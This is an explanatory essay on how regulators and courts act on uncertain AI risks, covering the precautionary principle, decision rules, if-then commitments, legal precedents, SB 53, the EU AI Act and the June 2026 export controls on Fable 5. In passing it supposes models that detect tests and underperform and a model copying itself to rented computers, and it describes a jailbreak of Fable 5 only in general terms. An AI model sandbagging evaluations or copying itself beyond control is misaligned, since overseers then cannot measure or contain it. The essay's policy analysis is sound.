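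People who want governments to act on weak evidence often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which also has a place in European law. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a weak form, in which scientific uncertainty alone is not a reason to postpone action. This form applies when the possible harm is serious or irreversible and inaction is riskier than a proportionate precaution. *Regulating AI* (2026) explains that the strong form shifts the burden of proof to the people promoting a technology. An AI developer would then have to justify a release beforehand.

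The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out the argument that an agency must do nothing until it is certain. An agency that uses the break-even formula already avoids this mistake. But the weak form does not determine which precaution is proportionate, so people who all accept it can still disagree about any particular rule.

The strong form gives a definite answer, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. If a hospital wants to use an AI system to help diagnose cancer, the principle forbids using it because it might miss tumours that a doctor would have found, and also forbids keeping it out because it might find tumours that doctors miss. Sunstein argued that people fail to notice this because they consider the risks of the new technology but not the risks of stopping it.

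The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that this objection defeats only careless versions of the principle. He argues that a usable version specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and which precaution to take. The precaution must then pass two tests. *Consistency* requires that the same version of the principle not forbid the precaution because of its side effects. *Efficiency* requires the agency to choose, among the consistent precautions, the one with the least harmful side effects.

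In the hospital example, suppose the agency acts on any plausible mechanism for serious harm. A ban fails the consistency test because it could lead to missed tumours, which are also a serious harm with a plausible mechanism. Requiring a doctor to check each result might pass. This avoids Sunstein's paralysis, but the outcome depends on how much evidence is required. If a far-fetched story is enough, someone can usually tell one about the precaution too, but if strong evidence is needed, the principle will not help with speculative harms.

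The principle has another difficulty when it relies on a probability threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a version that requires low-cost protection for any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient, meaning able to feel. If nobody can tell whether a system meets that threshold, regulators can't know whether the principle applies to it. The same problem arises for any harm whose probability is this uncertain.

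There is also a formal argument for precaution. Suppose an agency understands one option well, while the results of the other depend on possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the reasoning that, if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the cost of the second option. The paper shows that the safer option is better if

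weight given to surprises × its smallest advantage if there is one > the other option's advantage in the foreseen cases

Suppose releasing a model looks $50 million better than delaying it in the foreseen cases, after weighting, and the agency gives surprises a weight of 5%. Delay is then better if it would save more than $1 billion when a surprise occurs. This argument depends on surprises being mostly bad. That is plausible for a system that controls a power grid, but an AI system for medical research might also produce valuable surprises. The agency has to defend its assumption for each use.

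### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. If a claimant puts the loss at a billion billion dollars, the $200 million measure that averts a fifth of it breaks even at a probability of one in a billion. A claimant who counts everyone who might ever live can name an even larger loss, and almost any measure then passes this test.

Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007 and Nick Bostrom took up in 2009. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to repay it tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim barely believes this, but the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until it outweighs the victim's doubt. A victim who maximises expected value will then hand over the wallet. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in the claim that extinction would be so bad that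 preventing it should always come first.

One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some floor. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks expected less than once in 100,000 years. A floor is easy to apply, but the result depends on how people divide up the risk. Twenty separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, would all fall below the British floor, but their combined chance is about one in 50,000 a year, which is above it.

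Another proposal is to cap the size of the loss. An agency could count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive and value each life at, say, $10 million. Extinction would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A measure that cost $200 million and reduced the risk by a fifth would still be worth taking if the probability of extinction were about one in 80 million. The cap keeps the probability needed to justify action above zero, but that probability can still be very small.

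A third approach is to demand more evidence for larger claims. The stranger could promise ten times as much with no extra effort, so the larger promise should be less credible. If the probability of the promise being kept falls at least tenfold each time the promise grows tenfold, the expected value stops growing. An agency that applied this rule too mechanically would dismiss a real danger because of its size. It can avoid this by counting evidence that the claimed mechanism works at the larger scale, which the stranger cannot supply.

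An agency considering a ban should also look for remote chances that the ban would cause harm. A ban might move development to a country with weaker safeguards and so make a catastrophe more likely. If the agency counts a one-in-a-billion chance that the ban prevents a catastrophe, it must also count the similarly remote chance that the ban causes one, and it usually cannot tell which chance is larger.

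Many estimates of AI risk are too high to raise this problem. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 works out to about one in 20,000 a year, several times the British floor. The serious doubt is whether anyone can justify that estimate.

### When the agency has only a range

An agency may not trust its information enough to say that 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually describe uncertainty with narratives and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, which makes thresholds hard to set. If the agency has only the lowest and highest credible probabilities, it needs a decision rule that does not require averaging them. The table applies three such rules to the testing requirement with a 1% threshold.

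| Rule | When to act | 0.3% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The highest probability is above the threshold | Act | Act |
| Minimax regret | The worst mistake from acting is smaller than the worst mistake from waiting | Wait | Act |
| Unanimity | The lowest probability is above the threshold | Wait | Wait |

*Regret* is how much worse the agency does than if it had known the true probability. With the first range, the agency forgoes $100 million by waiting if the probability is 1.5%, and wastes $140 million by acting if it is 0.3%, so it waits. With the second range, it could forgo $800 million by waiting but waste only $180 million by acting, so it acts.

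The worst-case rule suits an agency that cares far more about missed harms than false alarms. The unanimity rule suits costly restrictions that people will have to accept even if they doubt the risk. Minimax regret is a compromise. For a choice like this one, it compares the threshold with the midpoint of the range, so someone who persuades the agency to include one extreme estimate can change the decision. The agency should therefore settle in advance which estimates count as credible.

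Sometimes different decision rules favour the same action. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether an action remains justified under each credible possibility. Mengesha and colleagues took a similar approach to government preparations, rating 13 capabilities, such as mobilising public institutions, against scenarios involving biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, without estimating how likely each scenario was.

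Most of the ranking rules placed mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. A rule that counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright changed the order and favoured containing AI systems already in use. Mengesha and colleagues rated each capability at most twice and treat the ranking as tentative. If a larger exercise with outside experts confirmed the ranking, governments could begin some preparations before they agree about the risk.

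Preparing for many scenarios also helps when planners foresee a danger but mistake its form. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but planners did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads through people without symptoms.

### If-then rules

An agency can also adopt an *if-then rule*, which sets in advance the response that must follow if certain evidence appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then its developer will add stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring.

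Rules that restrict AI only if dangerous capabilities appear allow people who disagree about the future to agree on a policy. Someone who thinks these capabilities will never appear should expect the restriction never to apply, while someone who expects them next year knows that a response is ready. A 2024 article in Transformer called this a form of evidence-based policy, since developers only have to plan and test until there is evidence of danger. Having the rules ready also saves time. If a government waits until a model is dangerous and then takes two years to pass a law, the law may come too late.

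The article describes three options: companies could make the commitments voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write the commitments themselves. The article favours the second, because companies under competitive pressure may break voluntary promises and governments do not yet know enough to fix the details. But a company that writes its own condition can choose one that its models are unlikely to meet.

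The arrangement depends on measuring the condition well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of new models are dangerous and that extra safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5%. A test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous is then 47% after an alarm and 2.4% without one. The rule works here because the agency should add safeguards only after an alarm.

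Now suppose the test catches only half of the dangerous models, perhaps because some of them detect the test and underperform. The chance of danger after an alarm is 36%, but without an alarm it is still 5.8%. The agency should now require safeguards whatever the result. If it required them only after an alarm, half of the dangerous models would go without them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that existing company rules often don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert, so tests with novices may understate the danger. Many rules also compare a new model with earlier AI models. If each model raises the risk by 10% over the last one and the rule allows any increase below 15%, every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. An agency that regulates marginal risk should therefore use a fixed baseline,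 such as what people could do without AI.

Outsiders often cannot check whether a company has crossed its own threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can claim to match its competitors' safety commitments while releasing models faster. Mengesha and colleagues add that people may disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold, which can block a coordinated response. They also want governments to settle beforehand who would act, and with what legal powers, in cases such as a model copying itself to rented computers.

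An agency can write a better rule by naming the test, the kind of user it represents, who runs it, and how soon the response must follow. It must also say how to treat an unclear result, since several developers reported in 2025 that they could not rule out having crossed a threshold. A developer gains by testing badly if an unclear result counts as safe. Counting it as dangerous gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test, but a harmless model may face restrictions while the testing continues.

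## What does the law require, and how have governments decided so far?

An agency can apply its own threshold for action only within the law. A statute sets out what the agency may do and often how much danger it must find first, and people affected by its decision can usually ask a court to check whether it complied. The main legal tests for acting on uncertain harms come from disputes about petrol, a solvent, broadcasting and animal feed.

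### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol year by year. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that this required proof of actual harm, which the agency did not have. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and no study had isolated the harm from exhaust fumes.

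In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the rule. It read "endanger" to mean a risk of harm, so the EPA could assess the risk and, if it was significant, act before the harm occurred. The court observed that agencies must sometimes decide "with little or no evidence at all". It also treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm could justify action, just as a large chance of a smaller harm could. The break-even formula expresses the same trade-off in numbers.

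The EPA still had to explain its reasoning. It had studies linking lead in the air to lead in people's blood, and a hypothesis that children were swallowing dust contaminated by exhaust. The court let it combine suggestive results that would not have been enough on their own. Four of the nine judges disagreed, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* took the close vote as a sign of how hard it is for courts to review decisions about the future. Later evidence favoured the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37%, roughly in step with the amount of lead in petrol.

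An AI regulator could rely on *Ethyl* only if its own statute had similar wording. No federal statute directs an agency to act against AI models that "will endanger" the public, so the case mainly shows what Congress could authorise.

### Benzene and the size of the risk

Benzene, a solvent also found in petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one. Most of its evidence of leukaemia came from much higher exposures. OSHA reasoned that nobody had identified a safe level, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

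The U.S. Supreme Court set the new limit aside in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), without a majority opinion. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a pro-business legal group, the leading opinion required OSHA to find a significant risk of material harm before issuing a standard for a toxic substance. The justices gave two rough markers. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. Between these markers, OSHA could use its judgement and make cautious assumptions, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

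The harm itself does not have to be more likely than not. Suppose an agency thinks the annual probability of a disaster is either 0.3% or 1.5%, and that only the higher figure counts as significant. The agency has to be more than 50% confident in the higher figure. In the earlier testing example, a requirement that the agency could repeal was worth adopting even if the higher figure had only a one-in-three chance of being right. The benzene test can therefore require more evidence for a cheap or temporary measure than a cost-benefit comparison would.

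The leading opinion was more lenient about measures that collect evidence. It allowed OSHA to require monitoring and medical tests, partly to check the assumptions behind its limits. OSHA later used this option for cottonseed mills. It found too little evidence of a significant risk to set a dust limit, but it required medical surveillance of the workers. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, medical experts unanimously recommended the surveillance, both to protect the most susceptible workers and to find out how large the risk was. An appeals court upheld the requirement in 1987, which makes the case a useful precedent for process measures.

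The benzene ruling also delayed a limit that OSHA had been right to propose. Workers waited nine years for it, until OSHA calculated the risk and adopted the same limit again in 1987. By then it estimated that 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit throughout their careers would die of leukaemia, compared with 10 at the new one. But the ruling led OSHA to justify the limit with a calculation that anyone could check. Its first explanation would have justified the lowest feasible limit for any carcinogen, however small the danger.

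### Deciding with imperfect data

US law doesn't generally require an agency to carry out its own studies. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in the same area. An appeals court blocked the change because the FCC had poor data on how it would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The FCC had repeatedly asked for evidence and received little, and the Court held that it was enough for the agency to consider the evidence it had and make a reasonable prediction.

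In *Prometheus*, the FCC was removing restrictions, but an agency could also cite the case to defend a safeguard that no trial has tested. Its defense would be stronger if it had publicly asked for evidence, because people who sent none would find it harder to complain that evidence was lacking.

Courts are less tolerant of doubts about an agency's powers. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even if the agency's reading is reasonable. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also required agencies to have clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. An agency that applies an old, vague statute to AI may therefore lose in court even if its evidence is good. Thorlin (2026) concludes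 in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Precaution in European law

The EU's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy but do not define it. In a February 2000 communication, the European Commission set out how it would apply the principle. Under this approach, scientists first evaluate the risk as completely as they can and say what remains uncertain. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. A precaution should be proportionate, consistent with how authorities treat similar risks, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It is also provisional, so authorities should review it as evidence arrives, and they may make someone responsible for producing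 that evidence.

The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in December 1998 because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had shown that this had harmed a patient, and the EU's own scientific advisers had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the dispute began. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

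The Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban and set out when authorities may act on precaution. They do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but they may not adopt "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (both quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment). They must first have an assessment of how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. They may disagree with their scientific advisers if they give scientific reasons of similar quality, which the EU institutions did partly by citing the advisers' own analysis.

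The claim that AI could help novices make biological weapons would probably pass this test, because researchers have specified the steps and obtained evidence on several of them. The claim that small losses of autonomy will add up until they disrupt society would probably fail, at least until someone identifies the threshold. The European test is easier to meet than the American benzene test because it mainly requires serious evidence of a risk and doesn't require a significant risk to be more likely than not.

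### Open-weight models in 2024

One of the first formal US decisions on a speculative AI harm concerned open-weight models. The claim was that criminals could download a model and remove its safeguards, and that nobody could then recall it. In October 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the question. The NTIA invited comments in February 2024, received more than 300, and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that July.

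NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and with existing tools such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with a set of warning indicators, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to the weights of some models.

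This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, when the available models were much weaker. But because nobody can recall published weights, the plan depended on someone noticing danger early. NTIA listed kinds of indicators to monitor but did not say what level of any indicator should lead to a restriction.

The monitoring also lost political support. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models. The Commerce Department kept its center for testing advanced models, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, the administration reportedly told the department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can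 do. If that is right, the government may still be collecting evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence has reached the point at which NTIA would have acted.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's SB 1047 addressed the claim that future models could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

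Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In a public letter, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so regulating by size could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in risky settings. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and asked experts to help develop them. The group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended greater transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

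A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the state block a release.

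SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the bill Newsom vetoed, so it is open to the same criticism that size is a poor measure of danger. That criticism matters less for SB 53 because the law relies on process requirements, which waste less when applied to a harmless model.

SB 53 also makes revision easier. From 2027, state officials must recommend updates to its definitions every year and publish anonymised summaries of the incidents companies report. But companies write their own plans. Outsiders can check whether a developer kept its promises, but they may have no way to tell whether those promises were good enough. The law also faces federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

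### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a similar class of harms. It uses the term *systemic risk* for harms from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely through the many products built on them. Legislators had no direct evidence of such harms from which to calculate a threshold, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

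The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list. The Act therefore puts the first burden of proof on the developer, as a strong version of the precautionary principle would, but the consequence is relatively mild. The developer may still sell the model if it tests the model, assesses and reduces the risks, reports serious incidents and keeps the model secure. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves.

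The Act left the details to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved almost 1,000 participants, and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Developers that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They largely set their own limits on acceptable risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

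Some participants complained about unequal access. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that the largest developers had attended special workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far fewer chances to influence the text. Consulting developers separately made sense because they knew the most about testing and would have to follow the code, but they also had the most to gain from weakening it. Critics pointed out that the third draft had moved illegal discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to an optional list.

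Carpenter's test for capture requires evidence that the companies shifted the text away from the public interest, so unequal access alone does not meet it. Anyone can see what changed by comparing the published drafts, which is more than most lawmaking allows. But people who were not at the workshops cannot connect a change to the conversation that may have led to it.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, though developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will handle a developer whose risk assessment it doesn't believe.

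### The June 2026 export controls

The US government took much stronger action in June 2026, on evidence it did not publish. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. He specified that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing. A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyberdefence.

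On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Atlantic Council, notes that the order conflicted with the voluntary approach the president had announced ten days earlier.

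Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports two accounts of it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow technique that revealed a few minor software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had not specified the security concern in its letter and had presented its evidence only verbally.

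Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a reason not to report a problem with Fable. This makes its report more credible evidence that the jailbreak existed, but the report does not show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero.

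The results do not fully answer the government's concern. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. One successful bypass might be a sign that others would unlock those abilities. But Anthropic had said at launch to expect some narrow jailbreaks, so finding one was weak evidence of a serious hole. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government saw a 20% chance of a serious hole, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak within days in 90% of models with such a hole and 75% of models without one. Finding one would raise the chance of a serious hole only to about 23%.

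The government published no assessment, so nobody outside it can say how it weighed the risk. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a specified group of countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country, and that it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. That is hard to explain if the government was worried about those abilities in general.

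The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so for chips bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release, since Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting very large numbers of its answers.

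Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. In a letter of 30 June, it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Axios reported that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

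The decision was easy to reverse, but nobody had stated the conditions for reversing it. Other developers could not learn from it how strong their safeguards had to be. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they need, and how easily others could find them. The first criterion measures marginal risk, and based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score very low on it. Anthropic would benefit from a scale that rates its own case as minor, but a published scale would at least let others argue about the score.

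### Why courts could do little about it

The legal tests described above largely did not apply to the June order, because the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. Unlike the EPA and the FCC, Commerce therefore did not have to collect comments or defend its reasoning. A court might still hear a claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June and argued that the order went beyond the export control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later, the government lifted the controls, which were most of what Legion had asked the court to undo.

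A separate dispute shows how judicial review can test the government's evidence. In February and March 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the documents it used to justify its actions. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of those documents, "The record is slim." Nobody has been able to make a similar judgement about the record behind the export controls.

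### A testing framework nobody can read

The June order may also have changed how other companies behaved. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now treat a "voluntary" system as compulsory because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticizes the administration. Its argument is plausible, since OpenAI's chief executive called the delay "bad news", but OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release without the threat. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, makes the same licensing argument, but Conner also wrote the Center's article,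 so the two are not independent support.

The government finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but has kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies had read it, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. This gives the large companies an advantage, whether or not they asked for it, because they can prepare for tests that their excluded rivals have not seen.

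Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they contained very little information. The government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, but in November it declined to produce the key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

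### Britain's voluntary testing

The British government promised in July 2024 to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. It has relied instead on the AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' agreement. Anthropic says the institute was among the groups that tested Fable's safeguards before release. In October 2025 ministers also proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could try out AI products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

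Britain has therefore invested in evidence before deciding on rules, much as NTIA recommended. Its institute publishes some of its research, including trials of how much AI helps novices, so other governments can use the results. But developers can refuse to give the institute access, and it has no legal power of its own to stop the release of a model it finds dangerous.

### Which decisions can others check?

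The decisions differ more in what outsiders can check than in how much evidence of harm the governments had.

| Decision | Evidence open to outsiders | Published reasons | Route to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report | Public comments and cited research | Detailed, including what was missing | Continued monitoring, with no set trigger |
| SB 1047 veto | Legislative debate | A letter, with no estimate of the harm | A new bill |
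| SB 53 | An expert report and companies' published plans | Detailed in the expert report | Yearly recommendations to legislators |
| EU Act and code | Drafts of the code; few of the companies' full risk reports | Partial | Reassessment on request; adjustable threshold |
| June 2026 controls | Mostly Anthropic's account and a leaked letter | None | The government's discretion |

NTIA left the best record of its reasoning. Readers who think it underestimated the danger can find the step they disagree with, and readers in 2026 can check whether the missing evidence has since appeared. SB 53's record is nearly as good, partly because of the expert report behind it. Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three people who led work on that report, will become its chief global affairs officer. This doesn't show that the advice was biased, but it is relevant when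 a developer cites the report.

The public record shows clearly how the EU's rules developed, but less clearly how they work in practice. Under the code, developers send their full risk reports to the Commission and publish summaries only where needed, so the public has to trust the Commission to notice a poor report.

A decision with a poor record can still be correct. The government may have had intelligence in June 2026 that justified its order. Publishing a working jailbreak would have helped attackers, which was a good reason to withhold the technique until Anthropic had blocked it. It was a much weaker reason to withhold the standard that Fable had failed, or an explanation of why the government thought Fable more dangerous than models that could do the same thing. That reason mostly no longer applied by 30 June, when the new filter was in place.
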